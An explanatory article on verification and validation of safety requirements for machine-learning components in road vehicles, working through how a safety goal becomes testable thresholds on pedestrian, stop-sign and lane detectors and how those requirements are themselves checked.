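# Verification and Validation of Safety Requirements for AI Systems

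## What verification and validation mean in systems engineering and in machine learning

Verification and validation (V&V) are the checks engineers use to gather evidence that a system does what it should. The terms come from systems engineering, the discipline of specifying, building and operating large systems whose parts come from many different teams. Verification compares a system, or a part of one, with its stated requirements, while validation compares it with its intended purpose. A system can pass verification but fail validation. For example, a brake can meet every line of its specification and still be wrong for the vehicle because the specification was incomplete.

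A safety requirement is one intended to prevent harm. "The car shall brake in time for a pedestrian in its path" is an example, but engineers cannot test it until they specify how soon the car must brake, which pedestrians count, and in what light and weather it must manage this. Engineers have decades of practice in writing and checking such requirements for machinery and conventional software. Machine learning disrupts that practice because a trained model learns its behaviour from examples, whereas a conventional program follows instructions that a reviewer can read. Machine learning developers also use the word "validation" differently, to mean scoring a model on held-out data during development. A developer and a safety engineer can therefore mean different things when they say that a component "has been validated", and the component may have been validated in only one of those senses.

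### Verification and the two kinds of validation

*Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, a section of NASA's systems engineering handbook, distinguishes the two by what engineers check the product against. To verify a product, they prove by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration that it meets each "shall" statement in the approved requirements. To validate it, they use the same techniques to show that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment, checking it against the concept of operations, a document that describes how people will use the system.

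International standards define verification and validation in nearly the same words. SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*, part of the online Guide to the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge, defines verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a system fulfils specified requirements. The ISO 9000:2015 definition in SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)* differs mainly in that the requirements are those "for a specific intended use or application". This difference matters because an intended use can impose requirements that nobody wrote into the specification.

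Engineers usually remember the distinction by two phrases from the software engineer Barry Boehm: verification is building the product right, and validation is building the right product. Boehm was concerned with checking documents that exist before the code does, though the phrases suggest that both checks wait for a product. *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* (1979) and *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984) both deal with finding problems at this early stage, while they are still relatively easy to handle.

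Requirements validation, which checks that the requirements are correct and complete for their purpose, is the part of verification and validation that matters most for safety. According to O'Reilly's *Requirements validation*, an extract from the textbook *Software Engineering*, it aims to ensure that the requirements define the system the customer really wants. A mistake in the requirements usually costs far more to fix than a coding error, because changing a requirement tends to mean changing the design and code and then testing again. NASA's software handbook adds that the documents must describe what the system should do, what it should not do, and what it should do under adverse conditions. Specifications of ordinary software often concentrate on the intended function, but accidents tend to come from behaviour the specification failed to prohibit or conditions it left out.

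*System Validation*, by Faisandier and Adcock, defines validation differently for each kind of requirement. Validating a stakeholder requirement means checking that it is justified, relevant to what the stakeholders expect, and complete. Validating a system requirement means checking that it correctly translates a stakeholder requirement into the supplier's language. The requirements-engineering standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 (2018) has separate clauses for requirements activities in verification and in validation.

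The main reference for road vehicles is ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety, which concerns harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Its top-level safety requirements are called safety goals. FAME's *Safety validation* (2024), an entry in a taxonomy of automated-driving terms, gives the standard's definition of safety validation: engineers examine and test to assure themselves that the safety goals are adequate and that the vehicle achieves them with sufficient integrity. Safety validation therefore assesses both the requirements themselves and whether the vehicle meets them.

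*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht et al., 2021), a survey of safety methods for neural networks by researchers from German carmakers, suppliers and institutes, interprets validation in ISO 26262 mainly as a check on whether the requirements are adequate. The aim is to find out whether the given requirements are enough to guarantee safety, or whether someone overlooked a type of failure or an interaction. According to the survey, engineers usually do this by extensively testing the integrated product in real operating conditions.

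Other definitions combine verification and validation into a single process. The US Department of Energy's glossary entry *Verification and Validation* defines this process as determining whether the requirements are complete and correct, whether the products of each development phase meet the conditions set by the previous phase, and whether the final system complies with its specification. The definition is thorough, but when someone reports having done "V&V" in this sense, readers cannot tell which of these checks they carried out.

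Sources also disagree about which activities count as verification and which as validation. Faisandier and Adcock compare verification with the system design and validation with the system requirements, so showing that a system satisfies its system requirements counts as validation. NASA calls the same demonstration verification. Faisandier and Adcock warn that their comparison may vary with context, and later in the same article they describe verification as checking a work product against its specified requirements, which is close to NASA's usage. Aviation and medical-device rules use still other definitions.

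Three terms, used consistently, avoid most of the trouble:

- *Verification* is checking that an implementation meets its stated requirements.
- *Requirements validation* is checking that those requirements are correct and complete for their purpose.
- *Safety validation* is checking that the integrated system achieves the safety it was meant to achieve in its intended use. ISO/PAS 8800, the ISO document on AI in road vehicles, also has a safety validation step.

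### Where the checks sit in the V-model

Systems engineers often draw a development project as a letter V. The left leg shows engineers breaking the system into smaller parts, the bottom shows developers building those parts, and the right leg shows engineers assembling and testing them. Wu (2024), in *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software*, traces the model to 1993 and starts at the top left with the concept, which describes how the system will operate to meet its stakeholders' needs. System requirements come below it, then the high-level design with the requirements on each subsystem, then the detailed design of components. Wu places the machine-learning component at this lowest level, beside the conventional software, the data and the infrastructure.

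In a car project, the left leg begins with the safety goals. *ISO 26262*, a glossary by the software vendor itemis, describes how engineers refine these goals into functional and technical safety requirements and assign those to parts of the architecture. The ISO 26262 standard also requires traceability, a documented chain from each safety goal to its test cases.

In the V diagram, verification runs horizontally from the right leg to the left, as engineers compare each component, each subsystem, and the whole system with its own requirements. Requirements validation runs up the left leg, as engineers compare each requirement with the need or higher-level requirement it is supposed to serve. Safety validation comes at the top of the right leg, where engineers compare the complete system with the project's original purpose. Machine-learning developers validate a model at the bottom of the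 V, while they are still choosing what to build.

Requirements validation needs no finished product, and NASA recommends starting it early. Engineers can validate in every phase using whatever that phase has produced, such as a model, and NASA links a project's success to how often and how diligently they do this during design. The earliest phases matter most because changing direction still costs little. Faisandier and Adcock say common mistakes include leaving all validation until after integration and relying on tests alone, since tests require something to test and an inspection or analysis does not.

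Engineers also work level by level because, if they ran only one global check on a complex finished system and it failed, they could not work out which part was to blame. They therefore check every element before it goes into the larger system, then check that integration has not invalidated the earlier results. A system that complied in one environment may still fail to comply in another, and Faisandier and Adcock regard no result as definitive until the complete system operates in its real surroundings.

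Pullum, in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, holds that the high-level definitions of verification and validation do not change for AI. Engineers treat the AI element as a subsystem and check it and its interfaces as they would any other, but the checks are harder to carry out. Machine-learning engineers in a survey Pullum cites named several problems, including the lack of an oracle, which is a way to determine the right output for every input. Without an oracle, it is less clear what it means for a system to meet its requirements. ISO/IEC (2025), in their draft technical specification 42119-3 on the verification and validation of AI systems, claim only that "some" AI systems can be verified against specifications and "some" validated against users' needs.

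The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) goes further and concludes that the V-model itself needs changing. On the left leg of the V in a conventional project, engineers write a functional specification for each component. A learned component's specification is, in effect, its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. On the right leg, formal proof does not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing.

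Wu is more optimistic about the V as a way of organising people. Practitioners told him that following it takes extra effort, but that its clear boundaries between system, subsystem and component help with familiar problems, such as nobody being responsible for testing the whole system. He interviewed only 11 people from nine companies, whom he found through his own network, so the finding is suggestive at best.

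### Training, validation and test data

Developers of machine-learning models divide their labelled data, the examples for which someone has recorded the right answer, into three parts. A learning algorithm uses one part, the *training data*, to set the model's parameters, which in a neural network can be millions of numerical weights. It adjusts them step by step to bring the model's outputs closer to the labels.

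Developers have to decide how large the network should be, how fast it should learn, when training should stop, and how confident a detector must be before it reports an object. They train several candidates with different settings, score each on the *validation data*, and keep the best. They also use the validation data to guard against overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples and does badly on new ones. If the training score keeps rising while the validation score falls, developers stop training.

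The *test data* stay out of sight until the choice is final. Developers then score the chosen model on them, ideally once.

A third part is necessary because developers use the validation data to choose among models, even though no model trains on those data. Suppose a team trains 20 equally good pedestrian detectors, each of which finds 90 percent of the pedestrians in a single camera frame. The team scores all of them on images that contain 1,000 pedestrians and keeps the detector with the highest score. The scores will differ by chance. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is about 0.95 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed scores lies on average about 1.87 standard errors above their common mean, so the chosen detector will score roughly 91.8 percent, although its true rate is 90 percent.

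Each score in this example is an unbiased estimate on its own, but picking the highest one introduces bias, even without cheating, because a lucky detector is more likely to win than an unlucky one. Real candidates are tested on the same images and tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the bias, while hundreds of trials or repeated tuning on the same images increase it. On fresh images, the winner's expected score falls back to 90 percent because luck on those images played no part in the choice. The team loses this protection if it dislikes the test score and changes the model in response, because the test data have then become validation data.

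The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts this vocabulary into law. Article 3 defines validation data as data used to evaluate the trained AI system and to tune its non-learnable parameters and its learning process, among other things to prevent overfitting or underfitting, where the model is too simple to capture the pattern. The validation set may be a separate data set or part of the training set, with a fixed or variable split. Testing data are used for an independent evaluation that confirms the system's expected performance before it goes on the market or into service. Only the definition of testing data includes the word "independent", which is right because tuning a system on validation data tends to inflate its score on those data. The definition of validation data does not cover whether a requirement is adequate.

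Houben and colleagues describe validation in the sense of ISO 26262, but note that machine-learning researchers usually use the word to mean simple performance tests on a selected dataset. The two activities differ in what they examine and who performs them. Machine-learning developers normally validate their own candidate models. Faisandier and Adcock, however, assign validation to experts from outside the design team, and the National Academies would have a separate team collect its own data for verification and validation.

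Test data are the closest equivalent in machine learning to *verification data*, which engineers keep apart from development and use to check the chosen model against its requirements. However, a test score of 94 percent counts as a verification result only if somebody stated beforehand what score the system needs and under which conditions. The score also applies only to the kind of data used in the test. Developers often take the training, validation and test data from the same recordings, with the same cameras and weather, and Houben and colleagues point out that a change in either can degrade a model on the road.

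### One pedestrian detector, validated and not validated

Suppose the detector with the 91.8 percent score is part of an automatic emergency brake, and the safety engineers require it to find at least 91 percent of pedestrians between 10 and 50 metres away in a single frame. The developers report that they have validated it, which is true in the machine learning sense. A separate team then tests it on verification data with 20,000 pedestrians and measures 90.1 percent. The standard error is about 0.2 points, so the shortfall is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the detector fails verification even though its developers validated it.

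They retrain it, and it reaches 93 percent on new verification data. It now meets its requirement, but the requirement may still be a poor one. Suppose the brake comes too late only if the detector misses the same person in ten consecutive frames. If misses were independent, with a miss rate of 7 percent, the chance of ten misses in a row would be 0.07¹⁰, or about three in a trillion. Real misses cluster, because a person in dark clothes at an unlit kerb is hard to see in every frame. In the extreme case, with every person in view for the same number of frames, all the misses fall on the same people, and the detector never detects seven pedestrians in a hundred. A detector with independent misses and one with clustered misses would both satisfy the requirement. An engineer could have found this flaw through requirements validation, by asking how the brake uses the detections before anyone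 trained a model.

Suppose the engineers now limit the number of consecutive misses, set separate figures for day and night, and confirm that the detector meets all these requirements. They install it in the car and drive the car towards a dummy on a test track. The car brakes late because the onboard computer, busy with other tasks, delays each detection by 0.2 seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels 2.8 metres in that time. The car fails safety validation even though the detector meets all its requirements.

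Conversely, with the old, flawed requirement and a faster computer, the same car might have passed every run on a sunny track with dummies in light clothing.

| Sense | What people check | Against what | When | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | An implementation: a trained model, another component or the whole system | Its stated requirements | On the right leg of the V, at every level | The implementation falls short of its specification |
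| Requirements validation | The requirements, singly and as a set | The need, hazard or higher-level requirement behind them | On the left leg, before anything exists to test, and again after changes | A requirement is wrong or missing, and meeting the list would not make the system safe |
| Safety validation | The integrated system in its intended use | The safety it was meant to achieve | At the top of the right leg | The system is not safe enough; the fault may lie in a part, in the integration or in a requirement |
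| Validation in machine learning | Candidate models | One another, by their scores on validation data | At the bottom of the V, many times over | The developers change a setting or choose another candidate |
| Testing in machine learning | The chosen model | The performance its developers expect | After the choice, ideally once | The expectation was too high, or the model does not generalise |

Only requirements validation examines the requirement directly. Most of the effort in machine learning goes into the other rows, where people measure a model or drive a car, and ISO 26262 also treats tests as part of the evidence that the safety goals are adequate. Such tests can reveal a gap in the requirements. If every part of the late-braking car met its specification and the car was still unsafe, the specification lacked something. But a good result may reveal little about the requirements, as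 with the car that passed in sunshine.

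## How a vehicle safety goal becomes a requirement on a trained model

The pedestrian detector had to find 91 percent of pedestrians in a single frame, but that figure was invented. In a real project, engineers must derive it by starting from the harm the vehicle could cause and working down through its design to a number that a developer can test a model against. Three ISO documents govern this work for road vehicles, each covering a different part.

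### What the three documents cover

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, including random component failures and software bugs. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the process the standard prescribes. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis and risk assessment, in which they list the states or events that could lead to a crash, such as following another vehicle too closely. They rate the risk of each hazard using the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). They then write safety goals to address the hazards and refine those goals step by step into hardware and software requirements.

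Every requirement inherits the ASIL of its safety goal. For software, the ASIL determines how rigorously engineers must develop and test it, but does not set a permitted error rate. A trained model will always make some errors, so engineers also need a permitted error rate.

ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. These hazards come from foreseeable misuse or from functional insufficiencies, which are limits of specification or performance. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) lists uncertain perception, ambiguous sensor readings and machine-learning model uncertainty among its concerns. A missed stop sign falls under ISO 26262 if a memory fault corrupts the model's weights, but under ISO 21448 if everything works as designed and the model overlooks the sign in fog.

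*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) tailors or extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system, and extends ISO 21448 to cover its functional insufficiencies. It also applies to some systems that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. The document includes a method for deriving safety requirements on an AI system. ISO considers the applications too varied, and the technology too fast-moving, for detailed requirements that would suit every product, so each project has to argue for its own requirements.

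ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who work under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or a more specific standard. This makes sense because a detection error causes harm only through what the vehicle does next. A missed stop sign may be harmless if the car also has the sign on its map, and the team building the detector cannot judge that alone.

The team developing the AI system receives allocated safety requirements and refines them into requirements on the model. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British standards body BSI, lists the duties this involves. The team must define the AI system's input space, meaning the range of inputs the system has to handle. It must trace each refined requirement to an allocated requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a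 possible cause of a functional insufficiency. It must also justify the refined requirements, and report back if the AI system fails to meet them or meets them only in part of the input space.

Refinement is harder for perception than for ordinary software. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can completely specify each component, but Salay and Czarnecki point out that nobody can write a complete set of rules for recognising a pedestrian. To estimate the effect, they reviewed the software methods in ISO 26262, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. Only about half of the verification and testing methods remain usable without a specification, even if people can understand the implementation. If there is a specification but nobody can interpret the implementation, 97 percent of the testing methods remain usable, but only 26 percent of the verification methods, which include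 inspections and walkthroughs.

For a neural network, which is hard to interpret, a refined requirement partly supplies the missing specification. It sets how often the model must be right and under what conditions, though it does not define what a stop sign looks like.

### From missed stop signs to mean average precision

Hawkins considers a self-driving platform that detects road signs with a video camera. The AI system first evens out the light in each image, removes noise and resizes the image. It may reject an image that is too dark or too noisy, which could trigger a safe state in the vehicle. It then draws a bounding box around each object and labels the contents. An object database combines these results with other information and tracks the objects over time. A decision component uses the database to choose the vehicle's actions.

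The engineers describe the input space in two ways. The semantic input space is the environment in which the vehicle must operate safely, and they define it through the operational design domain (ODD). The syntactic input space is the form of the data, such as the size and resolution of the images. Both descriptions start out rough, and the engineers add detail as they choose sensors and learn which features of the environment affect the model.

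The vehicle-level analysis produces a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, for which Hawkins gives no figure. In an invented example, the analysis allows one miss and the car meets 500 stop signs over that distance, so the AI system may miss 1 in 500 signs, or 0.2 percent. If the car drove only in a town where it met 2,000 signs in 1,000 miles, the permitted miss rate would be 0.05 percent, so the requirement on the AI system depends on where the vehicle will operate.

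The detector works on single frames, however, and the camera records many frames of each sign. Engineers therefore need to know how many detections the decision component requires before it acts, and how far from the sign the car must start braking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at a gentle 3 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 3), or about 67 metres, to stop. If it can first detect the sign at 80 metres, it has about 13 metres, or two-thirds of a second, to recognise the sign and decide to brake. A camera recording 30 frames per second delivers about 20 frames in that time.

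From an analysis of this kind, Hawkins derives three allocated requirements:

- The model must correctly detect stop signs on the vehicle's planned path in 95 percent of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- If there is no stop sign at a location on the planned path, the model must refrain from reporting one with a probability above 99 percent per frame.
- The AI system must place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

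A model that misses a sign in 5 percent of frames can still miss only 0.2 percent of signs, because the decision component uses results from several frames. If a sign appeared in three frames, misses were independent, and one detection were enough, the chance of missing the sign in all three would be 0.05³, or about 0.01 percent. But misses of the same sign can cluster, as with the pedestrians, so the engineers have to justify any conversion from a per-frame rate to a per-sign rate.

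The limit on false detections also relies on the rest of the system. At 30 frames per second, one false detection in 100 frames would mean about one every three seconds, and a car that braked each time would risk rear-end collisions. The position requirement matters because a sign may apply only to certain vehicles. A car that assigns a motorway-exit sign to its own lane could brake abruptly for no reason.

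The team then refines these requirements into a form that model developers can use. Hawkins chooses mean average precision (mAP), which combines the three concerns into one score. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Developers lower the minimum confidence at which the model reports an object and plot how precision changes as recall rises. Average precision is the area under this curve, and mAP is the mean of the average precision for each object class.

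The mAP score depends on position because a detection counts as correct only if the model's box overlaps enough with the true box. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the boxes are the same size and one is shifted sideways by a quarter of its width, the IoU is 0.75/1.25, or 0.6. The first refined requirement is an mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs. Because IoU measures position in the image and not in metres, the engineers still have to show that meeting this threshold satisfies the allocated requirements.

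The second refined requirement is that the model must reach the same score across the following conditions:

- rain and fog, each at four levels from none to high
- glare, either absent or at an angle of 0, 30 or 60 degrees
- normal, bright or dark ambient light
- no obscuration of the sign, or obscuration of 10 or 50 percent
- no damage to the sign, or minor or severe damage

These values make 1,728 combinations (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3), although some will not occur in practice and Hawkins describes the list as simplified. Without this requirement, a model could reach 0.90 on mostly clear images and still fail in fog.

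| Level | Requirement | What engineers need to know to set it |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | At most one missed stop sign per 1,000 miles (invented figure) | How many misses are acceptable for safety |
| Each sign | At most 0.2 percent of signs missed (invented figure) | How many signs the vehicle meets |
| AI system | 95 percent of frames within 80 metres; the limit on false detections; position within 1.2 metres | Frame rate, decision logic, speed and braking |
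| Trained model | mAP of at least 0.90, across the stated conditions | How the score reflects the three allocated requirements, and which conditions affect the model |

### Tracing a lane-keeping requirement

Few published studies derive a trained model's requirements from a vehicle safety goal in detail. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, surveyed the literature and found little work that systematically links requirements on a model to those on the system around it. Their criticism includes two assurance frameworks that Hawkins helped write, AMLAS for machine-learning components and SACE for autonomous systems. AMLAS explains what engineers need to demonstrate, but neither framework gives detailed guidance on how to write the requirements or show where they came from.

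In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) try to supply that guidance. Their example is a car that keeps itself in the centre of its lane on a US highway at 31 metres per second. A model detects the lane markings in camera images, a tracker uses them to estimate the car's distance from the lane centre, and a controller steers. The top requirement is that the car stays within the safe drivable area, with a probability of failure below 10⁻⁸ per hour.

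Two requirements on perception follow from this. The error in the car's estimated lateral position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the camera loses sight of the markings, the tracker may extrapolate from earlier detections for at most 0.94 seconds.

A conventional requirement might be that the lane detector shall output the lane positions whenever markings are visible. Shahbeigi and colleagues consider this inadequate for a model that will sometimes be wrong. Their template adds a metric, a threshold, the number of frames over which the threshold applies, a permitted probability of failure, a confidence level and the part of the ODD in which the requirement holds. They use it to limit false detections, missed markings and long runs of frames without a detection. Long runs matter because a hundred bad frames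 in a row could cause the car to leave its lane, while a single one may do no harm.

They then turn the component requirements into four thresholds that a model developer can test:

- accuracy of at least 0.889
- recall above 0.910
- precision above 0.995
- mean squared error of correct lane detections below 0.66 metres

The accuracy figure shows how much such a threshold can depend on its assumptions. Shahbeigi and colleagues want the probability of errors persisting through 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If errors in successive frames were independent, a model could be wrong in 86 percent of frames and still meet this target, because 0.86¹⁴³ is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Real errors persist, so they assume that the error probability grows by a factor of 1.05 and arrive at a maximum initial error rate of 0.027, or an accuracy of 0.973. They do not print the equation, but the figure fits the following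 condition, where *P* is the initial error rate:

*P* × 1.05*P* × 1.05²*P* × … × 1.05¹⁴²*P* < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

After about 75 frames, the terms in this product exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. Capping them at 1 would raise the permitted error rate to about 24 percent. The assumption about how errors persist therefore matters far more than the 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ target.

Shahbeigi and colleagues set the requirement at 0.889, which permits about four times as many errors as 0.973. They justify the lower figure by citing safeguards elsewhere in the architecture and results from offline validation, but they quantify neither and leave the full derivations to later work. Their recall and precision thresholds still use the stricter error rate of 0.027. The position threshold has a problem with its units, because the mean squared error of a distance is in square metres. A mean squared error of 0.66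 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres the car can tolerate.

The case study is more convincing as a method than as a source of numbers. It records a reason for each link between requirements, so a reviewer can see where 0.889 came from and question it. It also treats systematic failures separately. If the model always fails on a particular kind of image, no average error rate makes that acceptable, and developers must remove the failure and repeat the safety process.

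For robustness, Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the ODD into partial operational domains and attach the thresholds to each. They might start with a highway in sunshine, add the same highway in rain, and continue until they have covered every condition that affects the model. Road surface quality would be one such condition. Air temperature might not be, and the engineers would then record why they left it out. Hawkins instead writes one performance requirement and a separate requirement for the range of conditions. Partial domains make it easier to set different thresholds for different conditions, but engineers have to maintain many more requirements.

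### Driving models without a separate detector

In both examples, the design contained a detector, so engineers could allocate a requirement to it. An end-to-end driving model instead learns the whole task, from sensor data to driving commands. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes how an NVIDIA network learned in 2016 to steer from camera images alone, though only in simple highway scenarios. Developers now train much larger models on millions of hours of driving.

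*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two designs. A monolithic model is a single network from sensors to actuators. A modular end-to-end model has separate parts for perception and planning, but developers train them together.

A monolithic model may never output a bounding box or the label "stop sign", so engineers cannot measure its mAP. They can still require the car to stop at no fewer than 99.8 percent of stop signs, but they lose the intermediate requirements that would help them find a fault before testing the whole vehicle. They can score the perception part of a modular model, but joint training may lead the planner to rely on features that the score does not cover. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) observes that the end-to-end models that perform best are the hardest to break down in the way the safety standards assume.

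Public evidence for these models consists mostly of benchmark results. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of the field, finds that most papers report better scores and few offer formal guarantees. But researchers have begun to write requirements for other parts of the system and its development.

Ghalan and colleagues put the requirement on the steering command. Their simulated car is 2.164 metres wide and drives in a 3.5-metre lane, so it can move 0.668 metres off centre before it leaves the lane. This is almost the same distance as in the lane-centring study, where it limited the error in the car's estimated position. Here it limits how far the steering may deviate. Over *T* seconds, a constant steering error of Δδ radians moves a car sideways by approximately

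*y* = *v*²*T*²Δδ/(2*L*)

where *v* is the speed and *L* is the distance between the axles. At 8.94 metres per second, or 20 miles per hour, the largest tolerable error comes to 0.012 of the full steering range, or 0.84 degrees.

The result depends on *T*, how long an error persists. Ghalan and colleagues fitted *T* on one simulated highway and reused it unchanged on a second road. Their figures imply a value of about 1.85 seconds. With the same *T*, doubling the speed would cut the permitted steering error to a quarter. The requirement is measurable and needs no lane detector, but it covers only lane keeping. All the evidence comes from a simulator in which steering was the only learned command.

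Engineers can also place requirements on the commands that reach the vehicle and enforce them while it drives. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds a guard to a trained model without retraining it. Five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. If a command breaks a rule, the guard replaces it with the nearest permitted command. To be able to stop for a red light at distance *d*, the car can travel at no more than √(2*ad*), where *a* is its braking rate. If the light is 40 metres away and the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the limit is about 18 metres per second.

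In benchmark tests, the guard raised the task success rate by 15 percent and reduced safety-critical collisions by up to 53 percent. However, none of its five rules covers stop signs. Perception also still needs requirements, because the guard uses the driving model's own object detections and map of the scene. Radar helps it detect solid obstacles that the model has missed, but radar cannot show whether a traffic light is red. To rely on the red-light rule, engineers would still need to know how often the model misses a red light.

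Vision-language-action models create a further difficulty because they accept instructions in ordinary language. A passenger might tell the car to reverse while a pedestrian is behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) therefore specifies how the car should respond to instructions. The paper studies SimLingo, a driving model that runs in a simulator, in nine situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing. For each situation, it considers what a dangerous instruction could cause and what should happen after a safe one. A conventional hazard analysis would not cover the response to safe instructions.

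The resulting goals are that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. Both are necessary, since a car that refused every instruction would meet the first goal but be useless. Neither goal includes a permitted error rate, and whether an instruction is dangerous depends on the surrounding traffic, so engineers would have to refine both considerably before verifying them.

With large language models, it can also be unclear who can supply the evidence. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), a study of such models in vehicles, notes that a company may deploy a model without access to its internal workings. It finds the existing solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and for ISO 21448 incomplete for these models. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, which is whether a model acts in accordance with human values.

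Kou and colleagues extend the requirements to the whole development process. They apply System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to every stage of a modular end-to-end system for highway driving, from collecting scenarios to operating the car. STPA models a system as a control loop and is used to find unsafe control actions, even where no component has failed. In one example, the model fails to detect small debris because the training data contain too few examples. The resulting requirements include a dedicated dataset with its own labelling rules and a network better suited to small objects. Other requirements cover the training objective, the library of test scenarios and the monitors that decide when the driver must take over.

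This gives engineers something to check at each stage, even if they cannot trace an error to a separate component. However, many of the requirements have no threshold. One requires a "high-sensitivity" monitor to detect when the car is leaving its ODD, but does not specify how quickly the monitor must react or how many departures it may miss.

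## Checking that the requirement is the right one

A requirement can have a threshold, a trace to a safety goal and a written reason for every step, and still be the wrong requirement. To validate a requirement on a trained model, engineers ask whether the AI system would meet its allocated requirements, and the vehicle would be safe, if a model only just met the requirement. This question applies to every model that would pass, including ones that nobody has trained.

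### Expert review and simulation

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) treats this check as a separate activity, done after the team writes the requirements on the model and before it defines what data it needs. The engineers compare the refined requirements with the intent of the allocated ones, document the results, and justify their choice of method in the safety argument. The two most common methods are expert review and simulation.

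In a review, domain experts read all the documentation and judge whether a component that met the requirements would make the system safe. One way to do this is to look for a bad model that meets them. For example, one sample requirement in the guidance is that the model shall identify the presence of any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. If 95 of every 100 images show nobody, a model that always outputs "nobody" meets this requirement with an accuracy of 0.95. Similarly, a model that never draws a bounding box meets the sample requirement that no box may be more than 10 percent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian.

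Hawkins and colleagues offer these requirements only as illustrations, and they warn that relying on a single measure tends to produce systems that satisfy the measure but still misbehave. They also note that the same number of errors can cause different amounts of harm. For example, misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph matters more than misreading it as 30 mph.

For the simulation, engineers build a system that meets the requirements and observe how it behaves in a set of scenarios. They could take the true position of every object from the simulator, add errors up to the limit the requirement allows, and pass the result to the car's tracker and decision component. If the car crashes although the simulated component meets its requirement, the requirement is too weak. A run without crashes is less conclusive, because the engineers have tried only some of the error patterns the requirement allows.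 It therefore makes sense to simulate the worst component that would still comply, as well as a typical one.

Little published guidance explains in detail how to validate safety requirements. The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy maintains online guidance for both whole systems and components. For whole systems, its *Validation of safety requirements* recommends involving a range of stakeholders, who may disagree about what is safe enough, and using simulation to illustrate the specified behaviour. For components, the practical guidance in its *Validation of requirements on components* is marked "To be determined". Shahbeigi and Hawkins found a similar gap in AMLAS and SACE.

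The AMLAS activity assumes that the allocated requirements are correct and leaves the evidence for that to the safety case of the whole system. A team could therefore show that a refined requirement faithfully reflects an allocated one even if nobody has checked the allocated one.

### Reviewing the stop-sign requirements

Hawkins uses one threshold, an mAP of at least 0.90, to represent three allocated requirements on missed signs, false detections and position. Two hypothetical detectors, simple enough to score by hand, show why that is hard to justify.

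Detector A finds the sign in 90 percent of the frames that contain one, with no false detections, and never finds it in the rest. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90 and effectively 0 beyond that, so the area under its precision-recall curve is 0.90. It meets the refined requirement but fails the allocated one, which requires correct detection in 95 percent of frames.

Detector B has a precision of 0.92 at every recall up to 0.96, its maximum recall, so its average precision is 0.92 × 0.96, or about 0.88. It fails the refined requirement, although it detects the sign in 96 percent of frames.

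Detector B's false detections need not disqualify it either. On the invented route with 500 signs in 1,000 miles, the car is within 80 metres of a sign for about 2.5 percent of the distance. At a steady speed, there are about 3,900 frames without a sign for every 100 that show one. Detector B makes 96 correct detections in those 100 frames and about 8 false ones in the other 3,900, a false-detection rate of 0.2 percent against a limit of 1 percent. A team that followed the refined requirement would keep detector A and discard detector B, even though B does better on the allocated requirement for missed signs and meets the one for false detections.

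The score also depends on the proportion of empty frames in the test set, which the requirement does not specify. If half the frames showed a sign and detector B made false detections at the same 0.2 percent rate, its precision would rise to 0.998 and its average precision to 0.96, and it would pass comfortably.

Average precision favours detector A because the metric merges missed and false detections into one number, so perfect precision can make up for missed signs. It also changes with the number of empty frames in the test set, because more empty frames bring more false detections, which lower precision. And it covers the whole range of confidence thresholds, while the car runs at only one. A safer refinement would fix that threshold and separately limit the share of sign frames in which the detector misses the sign and the share of empty frames in which it reports a sign.

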